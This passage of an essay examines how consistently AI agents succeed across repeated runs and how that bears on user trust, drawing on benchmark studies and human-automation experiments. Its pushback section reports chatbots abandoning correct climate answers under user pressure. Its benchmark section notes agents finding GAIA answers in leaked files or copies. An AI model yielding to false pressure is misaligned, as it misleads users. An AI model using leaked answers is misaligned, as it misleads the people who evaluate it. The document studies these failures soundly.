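Running each task once can't distinguish the two models, since either would get about 90 percent of the tasks right. Yet according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), much published work reports only average accuracy, too often from a single run. Running each task twice is enough to distinguish the models, because model A gets both runs right on 90 percent of tasks and model B on 81 percent.

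Measuring a floor over more runs takes a little care. If a model succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the standard estimate of pᵏ is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

estimate of pᵏ = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If a model succeeds in nine runs out of ten and k is five, half of the possible sets of five runs include the failure, so the estimate is 0.5. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power instead gives 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Milletarì and Kundu show that this second method overestimates on average, because the observed rate fluctuates around the true rate p, and raising it to a power magnifies upward errors more than downward ones.

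More runs don't make up for too few tasks. On a test of 100 tasks drawn at random, the standard error of model A's average accuracy stays at 0.03 no matter how many times the tester repeats the test, because all of the uncertainty comes from which tasks were drawn. Model B's standard error falls from 0.03 with one run of each task to 0.006 with 25 runs. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating all 400 results as separate tasks understated the standard error by a factor of almost three.

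This is a particular danger with a model like A. A buyer who tries it on ten randomly chosen tasks has a 35 percent chance of seeing no failures. The model would then look perfect, even if the buyer repeated those ten tasks a thousand times.

### Choosing a model when errors are costly

Which model is better depends on what an error costs and how cheaply the user can catch it. Suppose that a right answer gains the user 1 and a wrong one loses L. The user can also pay c to check an answer. The check is perfect, and it turns an error into 0 because the user throws the wrong answer away. For a task with a chance of success p, the user has three options:

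- Using the answer unchecked yields p − (1 − p)L on average.
- Checking it first yields p − c.
- Doing without the model yields 0.

Checking is better than using the answer unchecked if the expected loss from errors, (1 − p)L, is more than c.

Let L be 20 and c be 0.5. These values might apply to a tax adviser if one bad filing wiped out the profit from 20 good ones and reviewing a filing used up half the profit from a good one. Now add a third model, C, which is weaker than the other two. It is right on only 70 percent of tasks, but the adviser knows which tasks it gets wrong.

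| Model and policy | Average yield per task |
|---|---|
| A, used only on the tasks it gets right | 0.9 |
| C, used only on the tasks it gets right | 0.7 |
| A or B, with every answer checked | 0.4 |
| A or B, with no answers checked | −1.1 |

The adviser does better with C than with B, although B is right far more often. Without checking, a model that errs at random would need to be about 98.6 percent accurate to match C. Checking can't close the gap, because at this price checking everything would yield only 0.5 even with a model that was always right.

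The order of B and C reverses if errors do little harm. Without checking, B yields 0.9 − 0.1L, which exceeds 0.7 when L is below 2. Someone who wants ideas for headlines may lose only a moment on each bad one and should choose B. The order also reverses if checking takes little effort. If the user checks every answer, B yields 0.9 − c, which exceeds 0.7 when c is below 0.2. But users can easily underestimate c. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends dividing total cost, including failed attempts, recovery and review effort, by the number of successes.

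B can even beat A when the checking cost c is very low. If the user can ask again whenever an answer fails the check, B eventually solves every task, taking about 1.1 attempts on average. Asking again never helps with A, whose failures are permanent. With retries, B yields 1 − c/0.9, ignoring the cost of running the model. This is more than A's 0.9 when c is below 0.09, as it is for someone with a computer proof checker, who should therefore prefer B. Retrying also raises the checking cost below which B beats C, from 0.2 to 0.27.

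### The value of knowing where a model fails

Model A yields 0.9 only because the user can tell in advance which tasks it will get wrong. Without that knowledge, A yields exactly as much as B, whether the user checks every answer or none. In this example, A's perfect consistency doesn't by itself help the user on a task they haven't tried before.

The map also has to be good. If it misses a share m of the failing tasks and the user trusts those answers, A yields 0.9 − 2m. C yields 0.7 − 6m, because it has three times as many failures to miss. A map that misses 5 percent of C's failures lowers its yield to 0.4, no better than B with every answer checked. A's yield doesn't fall that far until the map misses 25 percent of A's failures. The argument for choosing a weak model with known limits is therefore fragile, because the weaker the model is, the more its yield depends on knowing those limits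 accurately.

Rabanser and colleagues describe the better kind of failure as falling on a "fixed, identifiable subset of tasks". Model A fails on a fixed subset, but only a user with a description of where it fails can identify that subset, because repeatable failures are not necessarily foreseeable.

Repeatability makes it easier to learn where a model fails. If model A gets a task wrong today, it will get it wrong tomorrow, so every failure the user records stays useful until the provider changes the model. A firm that runs an identical report every week for a year could check it once and rely on that check for all 52 runs. A record of model B's failures doesn't help the user predict where the next one will be. The useful remedies for B apply to each answer individually, such as checking it or asking several times and taking the majority answer.

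### Whether enough competence makes a model predictable

A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so one could object that predictability will come with competence if models keep improving, and that there will be no need to measure it separately. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this holds at perfect accuracy, but they consider it irrelevant in practice because models are far from perfect on realistic tasks for agents.

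High average accuracy does limit how inconsistent a model can be, even well before accuracy reaches 100 percent. At an average accuracy of 0.90, the highest and lowest possible floors over five runs (the share of tasks solved every time) are 31 percentage points apart. At 0.99 they are about 4 points apart, and at 0.999 less than half a point. Some gains in competence are also simply gains in consistency. When Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model before and after extra training on business tasks, its average accuracy had risen but its ceiling over 20 runs (the share of tasks solved at least once) had hardly changed. This suggests that the model had mostly become more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do.

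But a model doesn't always become more predictable as it becomes more competent. Suppose a model has the same chance of success on every task of some new kind, and that chance rises over several generations from 10 percent to 50 and then to 90. Its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0 as its chance of success reaches 50 percent, then rises back to 0.64. People also tend to give better models harder work, so there may always be some tasks in use on which the current model succeeds only about half the time.

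Long tasks are a bigger problem for the objection. If a job has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each step independently succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For the job to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.99 percent of the time.

The difference between A and B also becomes large again for whole jobs. Suppose one kind of step in a hundred always fails and the others never do. About 37 percent of randomly assembled 100-step jobs would contain no bad step, so average accuracy would be the same as if every step had a 1 percent chance of failing at random. But each job would either always succeed or always fail, so about 37 percent of jobs would succeed in all five of five runs, compared with less than 1 percent if errors were random.

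Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful lesson from the same arithmetic. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with overall success rate s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing a 69-step job. At 99.9 percent, it has an even chance of completing 693 steps. An improvement that looks tiny on a test of single steps therefore lets the model complete jobs ten times longer with the same chance of success. This supports the objection if jobs stay the same length, but if users respond by assigning 1,000-step jobs, the success rate falls back to 37 percent.

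Real steps aren't independent, and Sinha and colleagues tested how much that matters. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best open model in the experiment made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because earlier errors made later ones more likely. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation history, later answers got worse. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect. The formula can also underestimate an agent's chance of success, since it doesn't allow for the agent noticing and fixing a mistake.

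### Averages over tasks of different lengths

The same ambiguity affects the time horizon, a popular measure of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Beyond pass@1* points out that a 50 percent success rate at some length doesn't show whether the agent is consistent. It might solve the same half of the tasks every time, or solve each task half the time.

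Users who need an agent to succeed more than half the time have to give it much shorter tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the task length at which agents succeeded 80 percent of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeeded 50 percent of the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a model that predicts a ratio of about three. It assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, as measured by the time a person would need. Ord withdrew this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis suggested that the risk falls as a task proceeds.

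*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of average success against task length can't establish that the risk of failure declines during a task. If the risk per minute is constant within every task but higher in some tasks than in others, average success drops quickly at first, as the riskier tasks fail, and more slowly later, when most of the remaining successes come from the safer ones. The curve then looks as if the risk were declining, even though it is constant within each task.

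Repeated runs can help here too, because they show whether successes cluster on the same tasks. Zhao cites *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, in which Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that an agent's runs of a task in METR's data all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent. In this respect METR's agents resemble model A more than the usual analysis assumes. Zhao found no evidence from the repeated runs that risk declines within tasks, though the method relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

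The uncertainty is greatest at high success rates, where users most need an answer. Ord compares two curves that fit METR's averages about equally well, but their estimates of how long a task an agent can complete 99 percent of the time differ by a factor of 20.

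## Benchmark experiments on models

Models A and B are extremes, and real models fall somewhere between them. Finding out where a model falls requires running it on the same tasks repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks. GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, provided 165 questions with short answers that an agent can find only by browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and an agent succeeds only if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. Each model attempted every task five times with identical instructions, and the team also wrote five paraphrases of each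 task. They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, which leaves only the kind of variation that batching causes.

### Repeated runs

The team publishes its scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which measures repeatability mainly by outcome consistency. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if the runs split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The team reports average scores from 0.58 to 0.84 on GAIA. At 0.84, between 17 and 25 percent of the tasks had mixed results, and at 0.58, between 44 and 66 percent did.

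Four models tie for the top score of 0.84. Three of them were right on 68 to 80 percent of attempts, but the fourth, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, was right on only 12.9 percent. It is consistent mostly because it keeps failing. The lowest-scoring models were right on 30 to 63 percent of attempts. The arithmetic predicts this dip for models that have become good enough to succeed sometimes.

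A fairer comparison would ask how inconsistent a model is relative to the most inconsistent model possible at the same accuracy, which is one like B. This needs a small correction first, because five runs make a model look steadier than it is. Even model B gets all five runs right on 59 percent of tasks, and each of those then counts as perfectly consistent. On average, the observed inconsistency is four-fifths of the true figure. If a is average accuracy and C is outcome consistency, then

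random share = (1 − C) / (0.8 × 4a(1 − a))

The result is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. On GAIA, it is about 0.30 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.45 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.54 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Princeton lists with an accuracy of 62.8 percent. Despite the tie at 0.84, Gemini's failures recur on the same tasks more than Haiku's do.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and therefore varies more between runs. In Princeton's scores for Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro both have an outcome consistency of 0.73 on GAIA. On τ-bench, Flash has a consistency of 0.73 and Pro 0.66, although Pro is right on 72 percent of attempts and Flash on 59 percent.

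That lead may not mean much. With only 26 tasks, the score moves by almost 0.04 when one task goes from five identical results to a three-to-two split, so two tasks could account for the whole difference. The settings also differed. Providers don't let users set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so those models ran at their defaults. The team classes Pro as a reasoning model and Flash as an efficient one, so some of Pro's variation may come from ordinary sampling. The same problem affects comparisons between old and new models.

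Agents also varied in how they worked, choosing similar kinds of action from run to run but taking them in different orders. On GAIA, the models scored between 0.71 and 0.90 for consistency in their mix of actions, and between 0.53 and 0.79 for consistency in the order. This variation makes an agent's work harder to audit, though it doesn't matter to someone who only wants the answer.

The team fixed two problems with its earlier figures before publishing these final ones. The preprint's formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so it treated a four-to-one split as no better than a three-to-two split. Agents could also find the answers to GAIA, for example in a file that the test software left accessible or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The study still used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools) for each. The team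 also warns that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

### Systematic and random error

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked what fraction of a model's error is random, because they wanted to know how very capable systems will fail. A system that consistently pursues a wrong goal poses a different danger from one that blunders at random, whose failures they compare to industrial accidents.

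They adapted a standard tool from statistics. Put the same question to a model at least 30 times and take the average of its predictions. The distance between that average and the right answer is the bias, and the scatter of the individual predictions around the average is the variance:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and it approaches 1 if the model is right on average and its errors only scatter around the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, the experiments measured distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions. Two other measures gave similar patterns.

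The coding tasks are the simplest example, because each attempt either passes a software test or fails it. If a model passes a test with probability p, its squared error averages 1 − p. The bias part is (1 − p)² and the variance part is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives the error-incoherence, which is p. Model A's error-incoherence is 0, because it never varies, and model B's is 0.9.

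A model that passes each test with a probability of only 0.1 has an error-incoherence of 0.1, although its results vary exactly as much as B's. Error-incoherence is therefore a poor measure of how erratic a model is. It is a better measure of whether errors would cancel out over many attempts, as B's would in a majority vote.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Their clearest finding was that questions drawing longer reasoning also drew more random errors. Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every try to one question about being disconnected.

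Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the team compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate. However, error-incoherence fell slightly when the team gave models a larger reasoning budget, so the comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes random errors. More likely, a model tends to keep reasoning when an attempt has gone wrong, in which case an unusually long answer is a warning sign.

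The results for size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. On the easy questions, their remaining errors became more systematic. On the hardest ones, the random share stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. The arithmetic for the coding tasks may explain a rise. When a model improves from nearly always failing a hard question to sometimes getting it right, p goes up and error-incoherence can go up with it, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become worse in any way.

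A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" Paper Overstates Its Case*, criticized the paper's interpretation of these results. It objected that the abstract emphasizes the settings in which larger models were less coherent, although they were more coherent in most of the experiments. It also argued that the experiments can't support forecasts about misaligned AI, because "incoherence" in this technical sense has little to do with whether a system pursues a goal coherently. Both points seem right. A model could pursue a bad goal steadily and still vary in its answers to science questions. The experiments still show that a good part of these models' error was random, and that more of it was random on long tasks.

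### Rewording and scoring

Rabanser and colleagues tested stability by rewriting task instructions in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They divided each model's accuracy on the rewritten tasks by its accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. On GAIA, the scores run from 0.66 to 1.00, so the most sensitive model lost about a third of its accuracy. On τ-bench, most of the recent models lost little, and Princeton scores GPT-5.5 at 1.00, up from 0.87 for GPT-5.2.

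The team was surprised that most of the same models coped well with real technical faults, such as a search tool that timed out or a database that returned its fields in a new order. They think the structure of a task matters. An airline agent can do only a few things, so a slightly misread request usually leads to the same action. An agent that slightly misreads a research question may start a different search and get further from the answer with each step.

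However, a model can score 1.00 without being stable. The measure compares two averages, so a model that started failing ten tasks and passing ten others would still get a perfect score. One model scored 1.00 for rewording on GAIA but tied for the lowest outcome consistency, 0.58. Some of the reworded tasks also weren't equivalent to the originals. One original asked for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Its paraphrase asked for the population of Paris, so the model no longer had to identify the country or its capital.

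A more general objection is that sensitivity to wording comes largely from the way researchers mark answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On many benchmarks, researchers mark answers by looking for an exact string or by checking which option the model gives the highest probability. A different template may lead a model to phrase the right answer differently, and a rigid marking scheme then counts it as wrong. When Hua and colleagues had another language model judge whether the answers were correct in meaning, accuracy varied much less between templates, and the models' ranking was more stable.

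The objection is persuasive against older claims that models are extremely sensitive to formatting, but how far it applies to Rabanser and colleagues' results depends on the benchmark. GAIA requires an exact match after minor tidying, so some of the losses there may come from correct answers in the wrong form. τ-bench is marked by checking the database, so an agent that books the wrong flight fails however it describes the booking. The small losses among recent models on τ-bench therefore fit Hua and colleagues' view that modern models handle rewording better than people had thought.

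Rigid scoring is also sometimes the right test. If a payroll program requires a model to output "1250.00", then "about $1,250" will cause an error, even though a person would see no difference between the two.

### Pushback

A model can also change its answer during a conversation even when the question stays the same. For *Can We Trust AI on Climate Information?*, which UNESCO and University College London published in November 2026, researchers objected to correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. Illingworth (2026) reports in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that all 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. The UNESCO report doesn't break the results down by model.

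Illingworth therefore ran a small test of three popular chatbots, using three false claims about the climate and three kinds of pressure: simple disagreement, a user posing as an expert, and arguments from invented evidence. None of the chatbots changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini called the claims false throughout. The free version of ChatGPT stopped doing so in five of its nine conversations, and in four of those five the user had claimed to be a climate scientist. Twenty-seven conversations are too few to establish how often each chatbot yields to pressure, but they suggest that the report's overall result could hide large differences between models.

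University of Arizona News reported a related experiment in September 2026, in which the university's researchers repeated false statements to seven models over long conversations. All seven were more likely to accept a falsehood when the topic was obscure. Some models accepted a statement, rejected it and then accepted it again, so their final answer depended on when the user stopped asking. The newest model was DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, and most were much older, so the result is better evidence that this failure exists than of how common it is now.

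A model is sometimes right to change its answer under pressure. An objection from a climate scientist is some evidence that the answer was wrong, and a model that never changed its answers would be useless to a user who had spotted a real mistake. In the Arizona experiment, four of the models corrected all their errors when given a second chance. But a user who challenges an answer to test it can't easily tell whether the model is correcting an error or just yielding to the objection. If the model changes its answer, at least one of the two answers was wrong, but the change doesn't show which.

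### Stated confidence

Erratic answers would matter less if users could tell from a model's confidence ratings which ones to doubt. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. They scored calibration as 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success. They scored discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 means the ratings distinguish successes from failures no better than chance.

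Calibration has improved in recent models. On GAIA it ranges from 0.38 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.97 for the best model, whose stated confidence was only about 3 points off. Anthropic's models were particularly well calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination has improved much less. It ranges from 0.57 to 0.80 on GAIA, and some of the newest models do worse than their predecessors.

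Calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. Between Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model was right 79 percent of the time, with a gap of about 21 points between its confidence and its success rate. These figures are consistent with the model giving almost 100 percent confidence nearly every time. So is the average squared error of its confidence, which was 0.20, since a model with the same accuracy that always gave 100 percent would have scored 0.21. If the model was almost always that confident, its calibration improved only because its accuracy rose closer to its confidence.

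The older model was wrong far more often, but its ratings gave a better indication of when.

On τ-bench, most models were badly overconfident. According to Princeton, Claude 3 Haiku's discrimination there was 0.41, meaning it gave its failures higher confidence ratings on average than its successes. The GPT models have improved, from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 0.52, was close to chance. In all these tests, the models rated their own confidence after the task, as an ordinary user could ask a chatbot to do. Other ways to estimate confidence may work better.

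### Whether failures follow human difficulty

Users who can't rely on a model's own warnings may instead rely on their sense of which tasks are hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether this works in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*. They gave models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families tasks such as addition, anagrams, and questions about geography and science, and compared the results with how difficult people found each task.

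Tasks that were easier for people were usually easier for the models, so difficulty helped to predict failure. But even the strongest models made errors on the easiest tasks, and much of the improvement from one model to the next came on hard ones. Later models were also less likely to decline to answer and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer instead. A user could therefore expect a model to do better on simple sums than on long ones, but would still need to check the simple ones.

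Those models are now several generations old. The exam by Kelly and colleagues shows how reliably newer models answer easy prompts. It has 136 families of four prompt variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers every variant correctly in all four runs, for a total of 16 correct answers. The top five models passed between 80.5 and 92.4 percent of families.

The published percentages show how strict this standard is. If a family required only four right answers, a model with an average accuracy of 96 percent would pass at least 84 percent of families, because each wrong answer can make at most one family fail. The weakest of the top five models passed fewer than that. A person who made random errors on 3 percent of answers would do even worse, passing about 61 percent of families.

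The top models do better than 61 percent because their errors cluster. At an average accuracy of about 97 percent, roughly 3 answers in 100 are wrong, and all of these fall within the 14 percent of families that the average top model fails. Within those families, the errors are random and the model still gets about four answers in five right. A user who asked one of those questions once would probably get the right answer and have no reason to suspect the next one.

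Some of the places where models fail are easy to describe. Errors in visual perception account for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols. Someone who uses a leading model for simple questions about text can therefore expect far fewer surprises than someone who asks it to count objects in photographs, which is more guidance than users had in 2024.

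Kelly and colleagues built their exam from easy questions that models were known to get wrong, so its scores are a poor measure of how often models fail on easy questions in general. To find a seed for each family, they put candidate prompts to five models four times each and kept a prompt only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. People also had to find the task simple and a failure absurd. Models presumably fail much less often in ordinary use than on this exam.

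The filter probably also widens the gap between ceiling and floor. It removed questions that every model reliably gets right, which would have added equally to both scores. It let in questions that a model only occasionally gets wrong, which lower the floor but not the ceiling. Some questions also got in by chance, since a question that all five models answer correctly 99 percent of the time still has an 18 percent chance of producing an error in 20 tries. Such questions are easy in the exam itself, which helps the models' scores. The panel's models were from the first half of 2026, so the filter didn't select for the weaknesses of later ones.

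None of this undermines the main result. Easy questions that the best models sometimes get wrong are enough to refute the idea of a safe region, and a biased search is a sensible way to find them. The exam shows that such questions still exist, but it can't be used to estimate how many there are.

### Whether the gap is closing

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly over two years while accuracy has risen. They base this partly on an overall score that averages consistency, robustness and the quality of stated confidence. Across the 15 models, average accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 percent, but the overall score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

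Part of that contrast comes from how the score works. Claude 3 Haiku, the least accurate model, already scores 0.92 for robustness, so a third of the overall score had almost no room to rise. Haiku also scored well for consistency because it failed repeatedly. With such high starting scores, the overall score would rise slowly even if the models improved a lot.

Comparing successive models from one company, one property at a time, avoids this problem. The table gives Princeton's GAIA scores and the random share, calculated as above, for two pairs of Google models.

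| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | April 2025 | May 2026 | March 2025 | February 2026 |
| Average accuracy | 46.7% | 79.2% | 52.5% | 76.2% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Random share | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Calibration | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
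| Discrimination | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

In about a year, these models became more accurate, more consistent, more stable under rewording and better calibrated, so a user of the newer ones would meet fewer surprises. But the random share hardly changed, meaning that a failure is almost as likely as before to be due to chance. Most of the gain in consistency is therefore what one would expect from the gain in accuracy alone. Discrimination got worse in both pairs.

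Google's models aren't typical in every respect. The Princeton team found that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. A model's consistency can evidently depend on the kind of work, since GPT-5.5 has an outcome consistency of 0.83 on τ-bench but only 0.60 on GAIA.

METR's time horizons show a similar pattern on longer tasks. In late 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours and 49 minutes. For success 80 percent of the time, the figure was 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter horizon at 50 percent, 2 hours and 42 minutes, but a slightly longer one at 80 percent, 32 minutes. The five-minute difference is well within METR's margin of error, but Opus's much longer horizon at 50 percent brought no visible gain at 80 percent. A buyer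 who needed work to succeed four times in five might therefore have chosen wrongly by looking only at the usual 50 percent figure.

On any fixed set of tasks, the gap is closing, mainly because models are making fewer errors. If a model reached 99 percent accuracy on GAIA with the same random share as Gemini 3.5 Flash, only about 1 task in 100 would give mixed results over five runs. The gap widens again when users move on to tasks that the model solves half the time. In most of these tests, the warning a user gets before relying on a wrong answer has not improved along with accuracy.

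## Experiments on people who rely on machines

A benchmark covers hundreds of tasks, but someone deciding whether to rely on a machine has usually seen only a few results. Those results can affect how much the person trusts the machine, how often they act on its output, and how good their decisions are. These effects don't always go together. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews in which students trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more. They complained that AI was terrible at math, yet turned to it when they were stuck at 2 a.m. with nobody else to ask.

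### Constant and variable errors

The best-known experiments on trust in automation used a simulated plant for pasteurizing milk. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in Automation. Part II*, had participants run the plant and choose between controlling its pump by hand and leaving it to an automatic controller. They varied how well the pump worked and how accurate its display was. The pump could have a constant error, missing its target rate by the same amount every time, or a variable error, missing by an amount that kept changing.

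An operator can correct a constant error by changing a setting, but no setting can correct an error that keeps changing. If a pump always runs 10 percent slow, for example, setting it about 11 percent higher fixes the problem.

Participants' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence significantly lowered their trust, even an error that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Participants used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they didn't. They monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

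According to Lee and See's review, faults that varied in size lowered operators' trust in a pump more than large constant faults did. This suggests that operators noticed how erratic the pump was as well as how inaccurate it was. They may have counted both against its competence, which would be reasonable for a pump whose only job is to hold a steady rate.

Later work casts some doubt on this difference. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students and then with engineering students and concluded that the type of failure had a relatively small effect on trust. Users seemed to care more about whether a failure posed a serious risk. An experiment with 12 people can easily miss a moderate effect, so the question remains open.

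The replications gave clearer results on how trust develops. In the 1996 experiments, trust rested first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability, the reverse of the order Muir expected. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) found instead that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues) reported two more experiments in which dependability again came first, and predictability and faith mattered later. Participants in the 2021 study also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike those in 1996.

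These results undermine the claim about stages, but they don't contradict the finding about competence, which is on the other dimension of Muir's grid. They also can't show whether people weigh competence and predictability separately. Questionnaires of this kind measure dependability by asking, roughly, whether the operator can count on the pump to do its job. An operator might answer no because the pump is weak or because it is erratic.

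### Steady machines and inattentive people

A machine can become less safe to use when its reliability is steady. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave 24 people three flight-simulation tasks at once. Participants did two of the tasks by hand while an automated system monitored for engine malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout the session for some participants, while for others its reliability alternated between about 88 percent and about 56 percent every ten minutes.

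People noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when its reliability varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, in which monitoring was the only task, people caught failures efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

One explanation is that people have limited attention and direct it where they expect to learn something. After 20 uneventful minutes, another look at the gauges seems unlikely to reveal anything new, so people turn to their other tasks. If the machine's performance keeps changing, they learn more from each look. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later objected to calling this complacency, because someone who misses a failure may still have divided their attention sensibly. This is a fair point about whether people are to blame, but it doesn't change the finding that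 they missed the failures.

This effect can cancel an advantage in reliability. The better of the constant machines missed about 12 percent of malfunctions. Suppose the people using it noticed a third of those misses. About 8 in 100 malfunctions would then go undetected. The variable machine missed about 28 percent on average, but if people noticed four-fifths of its misses, fewer than 6 in 100 malfunctions would go undetected.

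In this experiment, "constant" describes the failure rate, and individual failures still came without warning, as model B's do. A language model can therefore be unpredictable on each question and still fail at a steady enough rate that its users stop checking.

### Learning where a system fails

People can do much better if a machine's failures follow a rule. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game set on an assembly line. An AI adviser called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. A worker who accepted its verdict gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a button to compute the answer, with no gain or loss. The researchers had generated the definition of a defect at random, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

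At these prices, accepting Marvin's advice paid only when it was right more than 80 percent of the time. In the simplest versions, Marvin was wrong whenever an object had two particular features, such as being small and round, and right otherwise. One worker learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to conclude that Marvin was wrong about all small circles. Workers earned more when one such rule determined Marvin's errors than when two did. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features.

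The researchers then made the errors partly random.

| Marvin's error rate on objects that fit the rule | Error rate on other objects | Workers choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Rose over time to 100% |
| 85% | 0% | Rose over time to 100% |
| 70% | 0% | Rose over time to 100%, though workers found Marvin harder to trust |
| 85% | 15% | Stayed close to 50% |

Workers could cope with some randomness as long as Marvin never failed on some group of objects. When errors could occur on any object, workers learned much less. If Marvin got a small square wrong, the worker couldn't tell from that one case whether the error was random or the first sign of another rule.

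The payoffs probably contributed to this result. In the last condition, there was less to learn, and even a worker who knew the rule perfectly would gain only 1 cent on average by accepting advice on the safer objects, compared with 4 cents in the other conditions. The results may also somewhat overstate how well users in general perform, because the team discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying.

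People who understand a machine's weakness can sometimes work around it as well as avoid it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers had planted faults in an AI teammate. One version stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who worked this out could draw the enemies out of that corner first. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one that is hard to understand.

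This agrees with the arithmetic for model C, the weaker model with known limits. However, the planted faults followed exact rules that players could discover, while current language models' errors on easy questions often follow no such rules.

Updating an AI system can also make what users have learned about it out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats trust as a user's mental model of which inputs an AI will get right. Its companion experiments found that an update that made the AI more accurate could still make the team perform worse if the new version made errors on inputs where users had learned to rely on the system. Bansal and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider how many of the old version's right answers the new version preserves.

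### From answers seen to answers not yet seen

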